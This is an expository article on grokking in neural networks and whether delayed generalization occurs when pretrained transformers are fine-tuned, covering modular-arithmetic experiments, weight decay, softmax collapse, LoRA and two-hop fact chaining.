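# Grokking and delayed generalization when fine-tuning pretrained transformers

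## What grokking is and what would count as grokking in fine-tuning

Grokking is a sudden rise in a neural network's performance on examples it has never seen, long after it has learned to answer its training examples correctly. *Grokking* (Power, Burda and colleagues, 2022) named the effect after a verb in a Robert Heinlein novel and described it in small networks trained on arithmetic tables at OpenAI. For most of such a run, the network answers every training question correctly but does little better than guessing on the others. Then, with no change in the data or settings, it starts to get the others right as well.

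Most of the evidence for grokking comes from small networks that began with random weights. Fine-tuning instead starts with a language model already trained on a large general corpus (pretraining) and trains it further on a narrower dataset. The question is whether a pretrained model that has memorized its fine-tuning set ever switches abruptly to a general rule with further training. If it does, the common practice of stopping a run once performance on unseen examples levels off may end training before the model improves.

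### Training, fine-tuning and circuits

A network's weights are the numbers that training adjusts. The loss is a penalty that grows as the network gives the correct answer a lower probability. At each step, an optimizer, commonly Adam or its variant AdamW, changes the weights slightly in a direction that should reduce the loss. An epoch is one pass through the training set. Researchers test the network on held-out data (validation or test data), which is kept out of training, to see whether it has learned anything beyond the training examples themselves. Many runs also use weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step, so a weight stays large only if updates from the data keep offsetting the shrinkage.

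Full fine-tuning updates every weight of the pretrained model. *LoRA* (2021) introduced a method that freezes the pretrained weights and trains a small addition to them. The addition to each large matrix is the product of two thin matrices. For a matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 and thin matrices of width 8, the optimizer adjusts 65,536 numbers instead of about 16.8 million. On GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion weights, LoRA can cut the number of trainable weights by a factor of 10,000. Runs with and without LoRA on the same data are therefore different experiments, because LoRA limits how training can change the model.

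*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on the theory of deep learning, defines a circuit as a small subgraph of a network's internal variables that is enough, under specified interventions, to reproduce some behavior. A memorizing circuit, which stores each answer, and a generalizing circuit, which computes answers from a rule, can produce the same answers on a training set.

### Half of a division table

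Power and colleagues trained networks on tables of equations of the form a ∘ b = c, where ∘ is some operation. Each number is represented by an arbitrary symbol, so the input doesn't encode that 12 comes before 13. The network trains on a random part of the table and is tested on the rest. In the best-known run, the operation was division modulo 97, the training set was half of the table, and the network was a two-layer transformer with about 400,000 weights.

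Training accuracy was nearly perfect in under 1,000 steps. Validation accuracy barely moved until step 100,000 and took close to a million steps to catch up. Validation loss rose from about step 100 to about step 100,000, which looks like textbook overfitting and would normally be a reason to stop training.

The delay depends heavily on how much of the table is in the training set. For a table that combines permutations of five objects, Power and colleagues found that, with 25–30% of the entries in the training set, removing a further 1% of the data raised the median time to generalize by 40–50%. The time needed to fit the training set barely changed. With plenty of data, training and validation accuracy tended to rise together. For one cubic polynomial, the network failed to generalize within the allotted steps even with 95% of the table, so a long plateau does not by itself show that generalization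 will follow.

### Addition on a circle

In *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) determined what happens inside one small network during the plateau by working out the trained network's full algorithm. They trained a one-layer transformer to add modulo 113 on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs, using AdamW with a learning rate of 0.001 and a weight decay of 1. Each step used the whole training set, so each step was one epoch. The network fitted its training pairs early and generalized after around 10,000 epochs.

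The algorithm turns addition into rotation. For example, 60 + 70 is 130, or 17 after subtracting 113. The network's embedding (the table that turns each symbol into a list of numbers) places every number on a circle by storing the sine and cosine of an angle. At what Nanda and colleagues call frequency 14, each unit is 14/113 of a full turn, or about 44.6 degrees. After removing full turns, 60 is at 156.1 degrees and 70 is at 242.1 degrees.

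The attention and feed-forward layers then add the two angles. They do this with the school identities for sums of angles, such as

cos(x + y) = cos x · cos y − sin x · sin y.

The result is 398.2 degrees, which is the same direction as 38.2 degrees. The output layer then scores each candidate answer by the cosine of the angle between that direction and the candidate's position on the circle. The number 17 is also at 38.2 degrees, so it scores 1.

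One circle is not enough to separate the right answer, 17, clearly from every wrong one. At frequency 14, the wrong answer 9 sits at 41.4 degrees, only about three degrees from 17, and scores 0.998. The network separates them by adding up the scores from five frequencies (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52). At frequency 35, for example, 9 lies almost opposite 17 and scores −0.990. Under the simplifying assumption that all five circles count equally, 17 totals 5 and 9 totals about 1.4.

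Nanda and colleagues had good evidence that the network computes its answers this way. A weighted sum of these waves accounted for 95% of the variance in the network's outputs. Deleting any one of the five frequencies from the outputs greatly increased the loss, while deleting everything else reduced it by 70%. Four more networks, trained from different random starting points, learned the same algorithm with different frequencies.

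Because they knew the finished algorithm, they could look for it at earlier points in training, using two measures. Restricted loss is the loss when only the five key frequencies are kept in the output. Excluded loss is the loss on the training data when those frequencies are removed. By these measures, training has three phases.

- Memorization, up to about epoch 1,400. The network fits the training pairs, and the key frequencies play no part in it.
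- Circuit formation, from about 1,400 to 9,400. Training and test loss stay flat, but excluded loss rises, which means that the network relies more and more on the waves even for pairs it had already memorized. Restricted loss starts to fall.
- Cleanup, from about 9,400 to 14,000. Weight decay strips out the memorized answers, and test loss suddenly drops.

So most of the learning happens before test accuracy jumps. The generalizing circuit is already in place by then, and the jump happens as the model quickly removes the memorized material that had been masking it. However, both measures require knowing the finished circuit. Nanda and colleagues had no way to predict when the jump would happen, and nobody has a comparable description of the circuits behind most of what a language model does.

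In the same experiments, the network grokked when trained on 30–50% of the pairs, generalized at once when trained on 60% or more, and had still not generalized after 40,000 epochs when trained on 10% or 20%. Nanda and colleagues also saw no grokking without weight decay or some other regularization. But Power and colleagues deliberately used no weight decay in their division example of grokking, so weight decay can't be a universal requirement.

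Model size also matters. In *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, Song and Ye (2026) trained small transformers of many sizes on modular division. The smaller models that could learn the task did so with no delay, even when they had room to memorize the training set. A consistent delay appeared only in larger models, roughly at the size where memorizing an equally large set of random answers became faster than learning the rule. A large language model therefore looks like a good candidate for grokking, because it memorizes a small dataset very quickly. But pretraining may already have supplied much of the rule, which would make the rule faster to learn too. Song and Ye's networks all started from random weights, so we can't tell from their results which effect is stronger.

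### Why accuracy exaggerates the jump

Accuracy counts a question as correct only when the network gives the right answer the highest probability. If that probability climbs from 1% to 45% while a wrong answer is still at 50%, accuracy doesn't change, but a shift of a few more points then makes the network's answer correct. When thousands of held-out questions depend on the same circuit, the network starts getting many of them right at about the same time.

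*Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics* (2023) plots both accuracy and loss for a modular-addition run. Training accuracy reached 100% at about 2,000 epochs, when training loss was still around 0.06. Test loss had been changing from the start, and it fell below 0.06 at 3,000 to 4,000 epochs, when test accuracy rose sharply. Both plots show a real delay, though it looks more dramatic in the accuracy plot.

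The paper also describes a regression task in which the apparent delay was an artifact of how accuracy was defined. The network output a number, which counted as accurate if it fell within a chosen distance of the true value. The run appeared to grok for some choices of that distance but not for others, while training and test loss fell together throughout.

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo made the same point about abilities that seem to appear suddenly in larger language models. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) summarizes their argument that a smoothly improving probability can look like a sudden jump when it is converted to a pass-or-fail score. But *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) found that the turning point on two multiple-choice exams remained when accuracy was replaced with continuous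 scores, such as the probability of the correct choice. A claim of grokking based only on an accuracy curve therefore needs to be checked against another measure, ideally the loss.

### A narrow effect and a loose word

Grokking arguably matters little outside the laboratory. In *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable*, Jeffares and van der Schaar (2025) count it among the "edge cases" of deep learning, surprising effects that attract much research but rarely affect people who train models for practical use. They point out that grokking appears mostly on small algorithmic datasets and fades as the dataset grows, and that attempts to find standard grokking in realistic settings had failed. Researchers produced it in other kinds of data by starting the network with much larger weights than usual.

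They are more critical of how grokking is explained. They think an explanation is worth having only if it predicts something beyond the setting that inspired it. To show how easy it is to invent a theory after the fact, they "explain" grokking by counting the prime numbers among a network's rounded weights, a count that tracks test performance in their example.

*When Data Falls Short* (2025) draws the boundary less tightly, citing reports of grokking in image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs. It also describes the reverse effect, "ungrokking", in which a network that has grokked can lose its ability to generalize when it is fine-tuned on too little data. But a handful of image experiments is weak evidence that the effect is common in practice, and the objection about realistic settings still fully applies to language models.

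It is unclear what counts as grokking partly because the word is used loosely. Jeffares and van der Schaar note that its original meaning was informal, and later authors have applied it to a widening range of curves. *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?* (2025) uses "local grokking" for delayed gains on particular groups of data, having found no sign of the original, network-wide pattern. *A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models* (2026) more cautiously claims only an analogue. Song and Ye count any delay between fitting and generalizing as grokking, however short.

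Jeffares and van der Schaar still see value in studying grokking. The experiments need so little compute that almost anyone can run them, and they challenge general theories of learning. The work has already led to better measures of hidden progress during training and revealed a numerical instability in the softmax function, which turns a network's raw scores into probabilities. Fine-tuning is a reasonable next test by their own standard, since it can show whether explanations built on toy networks predict anything about the models people use.

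### Five criteria

A useful test must exclude ordinary slow learning but allow cases that differ a little from modular arithmetic. Five criteria do this reasonably well.

1. Training performance has saturated. It should be close to perfect, or at least flat at a level that the model cannot improve on. If the model is still learning its training examples, a gain on held-out examples has a simpler explanation.
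2. Held-out performance is near its floor at that moment. The floor is normally what guessing would earn, which is less than 1% for addition modulo 113. For a pretrained model the score before fine-tuning matters as well, because the model may already have the skill.
3. The delay is long in proportion to the time the model took to fit its training data.
4. The rise is steep compared with the plateau before it, preferably in the loss as well as in accuracy.
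5. There is evidence that the internal mechanism changed, from stored answers to a computation that covers new cases.

A case that has the lag without the steep rise is delayed generalization, which is the broader category.

The third criterion needs a number. Papers usually report the gap in steps: *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* (2026), for example, subtracts the step at which training accuracy reaches 99% from the step at which test accuracy does. But a gap of 5,000 steps is enormous for a model that fitted its data in 100 steps and trivial for one that took 100,000. The delay ratio corrects for this:

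delay ratio = steps until held-out performance saturates ÷ steps until training performance saturates.

The ratio can equally well be computed in epochs. It is roughly 1,000 for the division run of Power and colleagues. The addition network finishes memorizing at epoch 1,400, so its ratio is about 7 if the end point is epoch 10,000 and 10 if it is epoch 14,000, when cleanup finishes. Accepted examples of grokking thus differ by a factor of a hundred or more, and any exact cutoff would be arbitrary. Song and Ye would count a ratio of 1.1 as grokking, but a run with that ratio bears little resemblance to either of these.

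One weakness of the ratio is that it depends on the chosen thresholds. Song and Ye used 99% for training and 98% for validation because some runs hovered just above 98% for many epochs, and a stricter validation threshold would have counted those epochs as delay. A large pretrained model may also fit a small dataset in a few dozen steps, which makes the ratio large even when the delay is short. If held-out performance never saturates, the ratio is undefined. *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* excludes such runs from its average delay and lists them separately, which is sensible as long as readers look at both figures.

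The fifth criterion is the hardest to meet and probably the most informative. *Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon* (2026) distinguishes three events that are often hard to tell apart on a learning curve: fitting the training data, learning a useful feature, and reaching high test accuracy. In the simple model it analyzes, the useful feature can be almost fully learned while leftover noise from irrelevant inputs keeps test accuracy below the chosen threshold. The curve may then make it look as if the model learned the feature late, even though it learned it early.

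Evidence about the mechanism has to come from intervening on the network. *From Approximation to Emergence* warns that a probe (a simple classifier trained to read some quantity off a network's internal state) can find information that the network never uses. A stronger test is to delete or replace that internal state and check whether the network's answers change as predicted. In 2022, Power and colleagues published plots in which the output weights for modular addition formed a recognizable number line, but they did not test whether the network relied on it. Nanda and colleagues provided that evidence a year later, when they deleted the key frequencies and the network's performance collapsed.

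## Why generalization is delayed, and what weight decay can do in a fine-tuning run

Deleting the key frequencies showed what the modular-addition network computes, but not why it needed about 10,000 epochs to learn that computation. Several explanations have been proposed, and they have different implications for fine-tuning. If weight decay has to gradually remove the memorized answers, an ordinary fine-tuning run, which uses very little decay, might need millions of steps. If the delay comes from learning new features slowly, a pretrained model may already have those features and show no delay.

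### Weights that start too large

The weight norm measures the overall size of a network's parameters and is the square root of the sum of their squares. In *Omnigrok*, Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022) attributed delayed generalization to the weight norm. They trained networks at a series of fixed norms, rescaling the weights after every step, and plotted the final training and test losses against the norm. The test loss curve was U-shaped, lowest at an intermediate norm. The training loss curve was L-shaped, high when the norm was too small and close to zero at every larger value.

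A network to the right of the bottom of the U can therefore fit its training data without generalizing. Once it has done so, the training loss is nearly flat and gives it almost no reason to move. Weight decay, or some other form of regularization, then slowly reduces the norm. If decay shrinks the norm at a rate γ, going from a starting value w₀ to the favorable value w_c takes about

t ≈ ln(w₀ / w_c) / γ.

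Halving the weight decay should double the delay. Liu and colleagues tested this on a small network that learned to imitate another network from 100 examples. When its initial weights were twice the usual size, it failed to generalize without decay, generalized late with weak decay and generalized sooner with strong decay. When they were half the usual size, it always generalized quickly. Decay did not affect how long the network took to fit the training data, but the time to generalize was inversely proportional to decay. They found the same inverse relation over roughly two orders of magnitude in a transformer trained on modular addition.

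Large initial weights also delayed generalization on data that normally show no delay. On 1,000 MNIST handwritten digits, test accuracy rose well after training accuracy. On 1,000 film reviews, a recurrent network with initial weights six times the usual size fitted its data within 100 steps but began to generalize, gradually, around step 1,000. On 200 molecules, test loss dropped sharply around step 10,000 without weight decay. Liu and colleagues took this as a sign that training itself can act as a regularizer.

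They also removed the delay by giving the modular-addition transformer smaller initial weights and holding its norm constant. Training and test accuracy then rose almost together. This is their best evidence, because they changed the norm directly. But a network that can't enlarge its weights also can't increase its output scores as much, so the experiment doesn't isolate the norm as the cause.

Liu and colleagues argue that arithmetic is special because accuracy on it depends so heavily on the representation. On MNIST, the raw pixels are already a decent representation, and a better one might improve accuracy from 95% to 100%, whereas on modular addition a good representation takes accuracy from chance to 100%. They conjectured, without a fine-tuning experiment to support it, that pretraining reduces grokking in language models because the models no longer have to learn representations from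 scratch.

### Why the rule replaces the memorized answers

*Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (Varma, Shah and colleagues, 2023) gives a reason why the network ends up with the rule, which a smaller norm alone does not explain. It calls a circuit efficient if it produces large logits (the raw scores that softmax turns into probabilities) from small weights. Cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification, keeps falling as the correct logit grows relative to the others, so training tends to enlarge the weights even after every training answer is right, while weight decay shrinks them. When two circuits give the same answers, the more efficient one lowers the loss more with the same amount of weight, and training gradually strengthens it while the other weakens.

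In their account, grokking occurs if the generalizing circuit is more efficient than the memorizing circuit but slower to learn. They illustrated this with a simulation that replaced the circuits with two fixed lookup tables. Both tables were right on the training data, but only the generalizing table was right on the test data, and training adjusted how strongly each contributed to the output. When the generalizing table was efficient and slow to learn, it started to grow significantly around step 2,500 and replaced the memorizing table, which produced the late drop in test loss. When they made the generalizing table less efficient, test loss never dropped. When both tables were equally fast to learn, there was no delay.

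The simulation shows only that these conditions are enough to produce grokking in a system built to contain them. The theory's predictions about dataset size provide better evidence for it. A memorizing circuit must store every new example, so it becomes less efficient as the dataset grows, while the efficiency of a rule stays about the same. There should therefore be a critical dataset size below which memorization is more efficient. Varma and colleagues used this reasoning to predict "ungrokking", in which further training on too little data undoes generalization, and then observed it. They also found "semi-grokking" near the critical size, where test accuracy rose late but stopped at 83% in their example.

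According to the theory, the critical dataset size does not depend on the strength of weight decay, as long as there is some. More decay could make generalization come sooner on a sufficiently large fine-tuning set, but it couldn't produce generalization on one that is too small. Pretraining might lower the critical size. If the model already contains most of a rule, it needs little additional weight norm to apply that rule to the new data, and memorizing even a small dataset might require more. This point about pretraining is an inference from the theory, which Varma and colleagues developed without reference to pretrained models.

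### Learning new features late

*Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics* offers an explanation of the delay that doesn't require weight decay. It attributes the delay to a network that first fits the data through lazy training, in which its internal features barely change, even though those features suit the task poorly. The network learns better features only later, through rich training. Kumar and colleagues control laziness by multiplying the network's output by a constant. When the constant is large, tiny changes to the weights are enough to change the answers, so the network can fit its training set before its features have changed much.

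Lyu, Jin and colleagues proved a related result in *Dichotomy of Early and Late Phase Implicit Biases Can Provably Induce Grokking* (2023). As Song and Ye summarize it, large initial weights and small weight decay make training favor one kind of solution early and another late, which produces grokking in specific models. Both papers helped show that grokking doesn't always require regularization, although the evidence came mainly from shallow networks trained with squared error.

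The account is harder to test in transformers, where Singh, Misra and Orvieto (2026), in *Explaining Grokking in Transformers through the Lens of Inductive Bias*, found that the output multiplier does not cleanly control laziness. With squared error and plain gradient descent, a multiplier α makes gradients about α² times as large, so Kumar and colleagues divided the learning rate by α² to compensate. AdamW, however, divides each gradient by a running estimate of its size, which largely cancels the multiplier. Dividing the learning rate by α² then shrinks the steps. It also weakens weight decay, because the standard PyTorch and JAX implementations multiply decay by the learning rate. With α = 10, step size and weight decay both fall to a hundredth of their original values.

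On modular addition, Singh and colleagues found that larger multipliers delayed generalization with the adjusted learning rate, as the lazy-to-rich account predicts, but sped it up with the learning rate fixed at 0.001. The delay originally seen with larger multipliers may therefore come more from a slower optimizer and weaker decay than from a lazier network.

They also tracked the effective rank of the features just before the output layer, which measures how many directions the features spread across. It changed continuously during training, including when measured on the training examples alone. This is evidence against a sharp switch from frozen features to feature learning, and it is consistent with the finding by Nanda and colleagues that the modular-addition circuit forms during the plateau. The features most useful for generalization could still arrive late, which is the more important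 part of the lazy-to-rich account. The main experiments used one-layer transformers on a single task, with a check at three layers.

The same paper found that layer normalization, which rescales a vector of internal values to a standard size, can change the delay considerably. Singh and colleagues got the fastest generalization by normalizing the input to the feed-forward layer, while a network that normalized only the inputs used to compute the attention weights failed to generalize within 10,000 epochs. Without normalization before the feed-forward layer, the network's memorized answers depended heavily on the size of that layer's input, and removing the size information sharply raised the training loss. Most large language models normalize the inputs to both the attention and feed-forward layers, so they differ from the standard grokking network even before pretraining.

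### Rounding errors that stop learning

In *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability*, Prieto, Barsbey and colleagues (2025) ask why a network without weight decay often fails to generalize after memorizing its data. They attribute this to the limited precision with which computers store numbers. Softmax raises *e* to the power of each logit and divides each result by the total. In the common 32-bit format, adding a number below about 10⁻⁷ to 1 still gives 1. If the correct logit is 30 ahead of the others, their relative contributions to the total are about 10⁻¹³ and are lost to rounding, so the computed probability of the correct answer is exactly 1 and the loss is exactly 0. They call this softmax collapse.

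The gradient for the correct answer also becomes zero, which is enough to stop the network from generalizing. Artificially setting this part of the gradient to zero stalled learning in much the same way. In the modular-addition runs, generalization stopped when collapse began, which happened earlier with 32-bit than with 64-bit arithmetic. With little training data, collapse began before test accuracy had improved at all.

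The logits become so large because scaling them up is an easy way to reduce the loss. If the correct answer has a logit of 2 and the only other answer has a logit of 1, the correct answer has a probability of 73%. Doubling both logits raises this to 88% without changing which answer wins. Prieto and colleagues found that, after a network reached 100% training accuracy, its gradients pointed mostly in the direction that scales up the logits. They built an optimizer that removes that part of the gradient, and the network generalized without a long period of overfitting first.

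They also replaced softmax with StableMax, which grows linearly for positive scores. Networks with ordinary softmax had stayed at chance when trained on 40% of the modular-addition table without weight decay. With StableMax they grokked, and their weight norm *increased* substantially as they did.

A falling norm is therefore not necessary for grokking. It may still contribute in runs that use weight decay, but it could also be a by-product of whatever makes the network generalize. The fixed-norm experiment in *Omnigrok* fits either view, since limiting the size of the weights also limits how large the logits can grow. Weight decay is often needed in practice because, on the softmax account, it keeps the logits small enough for learning to continue.

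A long plateau in fine-tuning can therefore be caused by vanishing gradients. A model that assigns a probability of exactly 1 to every training answer gets almost no gradient from the training data, however long the run continues. Prieto and colleagues found that lowering the softmax's precision to 16 bits brought on collapse sooner and reduced test performance. When looking for grokking in a fine-tuning run, it is worth checking that the gradients haven't disappeared.

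### A formula for the delay

Truong, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking*, turned the norm account into a quantitative law. Let T_mem be the step at which the network has memorized the training set and T_grok the step at which it generalizes. Their law is

T_grok − T_mem = Θ( (1/γ_eff) · log( ‖θ_mem‖² / ‖θ_post‖² ) ).

Here ‖θ_mem‖ and ‖θ_post‖ are the weight norms at memorization and after grokking, and γ_eff is the effective rate at which the squared norm shrinks per step. The symbol Θ means "proportional to, within constant factors". The law closely resembles the estimate in *Omnigrok*, apart from its formal bounds.

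The paper reports 293 runs on small tasks. In one set, a one-layer transformer was trained on modular addition with seven moduli. The measured delays correlated with the predicted ones at 0.91. With modulus 97, for example, the squared norm fell on average from 4,297 to 307. The predicted delay was 1,322 steps, and the measured delay was 950.

Truong and colleagues measured the squared weight norm shrinking at a rate of about 0.0014 per step, which is slower than the 0.002 that weight decay alone would give. If each weight shrinks by 0.1% per step, the squared norm shrinks by about 0.2%. The 0.002 rate also reproduces their prediction for modulus 97: ln(4,297/307) is 2.64, and 2.64/0.002 is 1,320 steps. Gradients presumably offset part of the shrinkage. They expected a rate of 0.001 from the learning rate and decay and attribute the difference to AdamW, but the numbers don't require AdamW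 to have sped up the shrinkage.

Other results fit the law less well. If the norm ratio stayed the same, reducing the learning rate from 0.001 to 0.0001 should have made generalization take about ten times as long. Instead, the average time rose from 1,760 to 100,350 steps, a factor of 57. Fine-tuning uses even smaller learning rates, so the law could badly underestimate its delays.

The runs with weak decay don't show whether weak decay prevents grokking. None generalized at a weight decay of 0.01, and the paper treats this as a regime without grokking. But those runs stopped at 15,000 steps, by which time decay alone would have shrunk the weights by only 14%. At 0.1, generalization took 12,700 steps on average, so if the time needed is inversely proportional to the decay, it would take about 127,000 steps at 0.01. Too much decay did prevent grokking in most runs, with only three of ten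 generalizing at 2 and none at 5.

*A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* gives a more serious reason for caution. It also trained one-layer transformers to add modulo 97, with the same learning rate and weight decay as the main runs of Truong and colleagues, but its average delay was 50,800 steps, about 50 times as long as theirs. Its transformer was wider, and it trained on 20% of the addition table instead of 50%. If shrinkage at 0.002 per step explained this delay, the squared norm would have fallen by a factor of more than 10⁴⁰. Something besides the decay rate, most likely the smaller amount of data, must account for most of the delay.

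Truong and colleagues also prove that any delay requires the norm to fall. The proof assumes weight decay, so it doesn't conflict with the StableMax runs, but it can't establish that grokking in general requires a falling norm.

### A race between memorizing and learning the rule

In Song and Ye's experiments, the delay began roughly at the model size where memorizing random answers became faster than learning the rule. Memorization time depended mainly on how much of the model's capacity the data would fill, so larger models memorized the same amount of data faster. Song and Ye estimated capacity at 0.785 bits per weight, which means half of the division table modulo 97 would fill a model of about 39,000 weights.

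Across ten moduli, the size at which the two times crossed predicted the order of the observed starting points of grokking almost perfectly, with a correlation of 0.988. The predicted sizes were typically about 48% too high, and this offset changed with the training settings, so each new setup would need its own calibration.

Larger models do not necessarily grok more. In the curves that Song and Ye fitted, memorization time levels off at a few epochs as models grow, while the time needed to learn the rule keeps falling. The curves cross again, and the delay disappears. Song and Ye also predicted that no model size would show a consistent delay for moduli above about 168. That boundary was approximate, since five cases appeared at 173, 181 and 191, but none appeared at 193, 197 or 199. Extending these curves to language models with billions of weights would be speculation.

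The method would transfer easily, however. One could fine-tune one copy of a pretrained model on a dataset and another on the same questions with random answers, then compare how long each takes. A delay would be plausible only if memorization was clearly faster. The comparison would measure the net effect of pretraining.

### The decay time constant

Apart from the gradient update, AdamW multiplies each weight by (1 − ηλ) at every step, where η is the learning rate and λ is the weight decay. After *t* steps, decay alone would shrink a weight to about e^(−ηλt) of its initial size. The decay time constant, 1/(ηλ), is the number of steps it would take to reach about 37%.

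For the modular-addition network of Nanda and colleagues, η was 0.001 and λ was 1, so the time constant was 1,000 steps. The network generalized after about ten time constants. In the next section's two-hop experiment, where a transformer learns to chain two facts, the time constant is 100,000 steps and the transformer generalizes near step 700,000, after about seven time constants.

In a fine-tuning run with a learning rate of 0.00001 and a weight decay of 0.01 (PyTorch's default for AdamW), the time constant is 10 million steps, or about 116 days at one step per second. Three epochs on 10,000 examples in batches of 16 take 1,875 steps, during which decay shrinks the weights by about 0.02%. Training 100 times as long would shrink them by less than 2%. Many fine-tuning runs also lower the learning rate steadily to zero, which halves the total decay.

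| Run | Time constant (steps) | Generalization (steps) | Time constants |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Modular addition, Nanda and colleagues | 1,000 | about 10,000 | 10 |
| Modular addition, Truong and colleagues, λ = 1 | 1,000 | 1,840 | 1.8 |
| Modular addition, Truong and colleagues, λ = 0.1 | 10,000 | 12,700 | 1.3 |
| Modular addition, *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* | 1,000 | 54,000 | 54 |
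| Two-hop questions | 100,000 | about 700,000 | 7 |
| Example of full fine-tuning | 10 million | unknown | unknown |

These calculated figures don't predict when a fine-tuned model will grok. The number of time constants ranges from 1.3 to 54 even among the modular-addition runs, so the similar values of 7 and 10 may well be a coincidence. Power and colleagues' division network grokked without any weight decay, which makes its time constant infinite. The calculation does show that, at ordinary fine-tuning settings, weight decay is far too slow to remove memorized answers by itself. If such a run groks within a few thousand steps, something else must be responsible.

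At a learning rate of 0.00001, matching the 1,000-step time constant of the modular-addition network would require a weight decay of 100. In full fine-tuning, that decay would shrink the pretrained weights as well as the changes made since. Abilities that the fine-tuning data don't exercise would have no gradients to maintain them and would fade along with the memorized answers. This problem doesn't arise when training from random weights, because the network has no pretrained abilities.

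### Why LoRA changes the direction of decay

LoRA avoids this problem because it freezes the pretrained weights. For a pretrained matrix W₀, the model uses

W = W₀ + BA,

where B and A are the thin matrices that training adjusts (leaving out a constant scaling factor). Weight decay applies only to B and A. As they shrink toward zero, their product does too, and W returns to W₀. Decay therefore pulls a LoRA model toward its pretrained state, whereas in full fine-tuning it pulls all the weights toward zero.

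The product also shrinks faster than its factors. If one entry of BA is 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06, halving both factors reduces it to 0.015, a quarter of its original value. The time constant of BA under decay alone is therefore 1/(2ηλ), half that of each factor. With a learning rate η of 0.0002 and a weight decay λ of 0.01, it is 250,000 steps. Raising the decay to 1 would cut it to 2,500 steps without damaging the frozen weights, so a LoRA run with unusually strong decay would be a practical way to test whether decay can produce grokking in a pretrained model.

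Such a run wouldn't necessarily favor the rule, though. Circuit efficiency here depends on how large an addition each solution needs. If the pretrained model can already do most of the computation, a small addition may be enough to apply it to the new task, while memorizing thousands of answers takes a larger one. If the model has to build the rule from nothing, memorization could need the smaller addition. The rule also might not fit into thin matrices of the chosen width, in which case further training would never produce it. A failure to grok with LoRA is therefore weak evidence about full fine-tuning.

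### If fine-tuning is lazy

Large pretrained models can often learn a new task with small changes to their weights, which makes lazy training a natural description of fine-tuning. In its mathematical form, often called the kernel view, it approximates the model's output by a straight line around the pretrained weights θ₀:

f(x; θ) ≈ f(x; θ₀) + ∇f(x; θ₀) · (θ − θ₀).

The gradient ∇f(x; θ₀) measures how the output for an input *x* responds to a small change in each weight. For a given input, it depends only on the pretrained model, so it acts as a fixed list of features. Fine-tuning only learns how much to use each feature.

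On this view, generalization depends on whether pretraining has supplied the right features. If it has, held-out performance should usually improve while the model is fitting its training data. If it hasn't, the model can still memorize the training set, because it has far more weights than examples, but training longer won't create the missing features. The mechanism doesn't change late in training in either case.

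A late improvement in accuracy remains possible. Even a linear classifier trained with cross-entropy keeps adjusting its decision boundary after it has classified every training example correctly, so its answers on some held-out examples may change. A late improvement of this kind would count as delayed generalization, but it wouldn't meet the fifth criterion for grokking.

The kernel view stops applying once the weights have moved so far that the linear approximation fails. High learning rates or very long training could move them that far. Under the lazy-to-rich account, the model could then grok if its pretrained features suit the task poorly. The best place to look for grokking is therefore a run that substantially changes the model's features, on a task whose rule the pretrained model lacks. Measuring those features before and after a late rise in test accuracy would help distinguish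 the two explanations.

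## Two-hop reasoning in transformers trained from scratch

Modular addition involves one rule and no facts, but people often fine-tune language models to teach them facts. In *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners*, Wang, Yue and colleagues (2024) found a long delay before generalization on a task closer to this use. Their transformer memorizes thousands of facts and must learn to chain them together. It starts from random weights, but researchers have since given pretrained models the same kind of task, so this is the most useful from-scratch result to compare them with.

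### A network that learns to chain facts

If Barack's wife is Michelle and Michelle was born in 1964, then Barack's wife was born in 1964. The two premises are atomic facts, each stating a single relation between two entities, and the conclusion is an inferred fact. "When was Barack's wife born?" is a two-hop question. Michelle is its bridge entity, because the answer depends on her but the question doesn't name her. The network has to answer without writing out the intermediate step.

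Wang and colleagues invented their facts so that they knew exactly what the network was trained on. They created 2,000 entities and 200 relations, and gave each entity 20 relations that each led to another random entity, for a total of 40,000 atomic facts. Each entity and relation is a single symbol, so a two-hop question is three symbols (a starting entity and two relations) and the answer is a fourth.

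The training set contained all 40,000 atomic facts. It also contained inferred facts built from 38,000 of these atomic facts (the chained facts). The network saw the other 2,000 (the isolated facts) only on their own. Wang and colleagues then tested the network separately on new combinations of chained facts and on combinations of isolated facts.

The inferred-to-atomic ratio, φ, is the number of inferred facts in the training set divided by the number of atomic facts chained to produce them. In the main run φ was 7.2, which meant about 274,000 inferred facts. The network was an eight-layer transformer built like GPT-2.

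In Wang and colleagues' experiment, training accuracy passed 99% at about step 14,000. Until then, accuracy on new combinations of chained facts had never exceeded 9.2%. That accuracy kept improving and came close to 100% at roughly step 700,000, a delay ratio of about 50. At their batch size, the network fitted its training set in about 23 epochs and needed more than 1,100 to generalize. It never learned to combine isolated facts, even after 2 million training steps.

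The plateau is less distinct than in modular arithmetic. Guessing among 2,000 entities would be right 0.05% of the time, so at 9.2% accuracy the network had already begun to generalize before it finished memorizing. Wang and colleagues also say that accuracy kept improving with longer training, which sounds more gradual than the jump in the division experiment. But the delay was long, and they have unusually good evidence that the network changed how it answers.

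The pattern held up well across changes to the setup. Larger networks needed fewer training steps but behaved the same way. Splitting each entity's name into two symbols, like a first and last name, slowed generalization when many entities shared a symbol, but didn't prevent it. Stronger weight decay sped up generalization.

### Two lookups in different layers

Wang and colleagues used two methods to work out how the trained network answers a question. The logit lens passes an intermediate state directly to the output layer to show which symbol it most resembles. Causal tracing, a three-step form of activation patching, tests whether the answer depends on that state.

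1. Run the network on a question and record its answer.
2. Change one symbol, such as the first relation, so that the answer changes. Run the network again and save its internal state at that symbol's position in one layer.
3. Run the original question again, but replace the state at that position and layer with the saved one, and check whether the answer changes.

They repeated this on 300 questions from the training set. The share of questions whose answers change measures how strongly the output depends on the chosen state.

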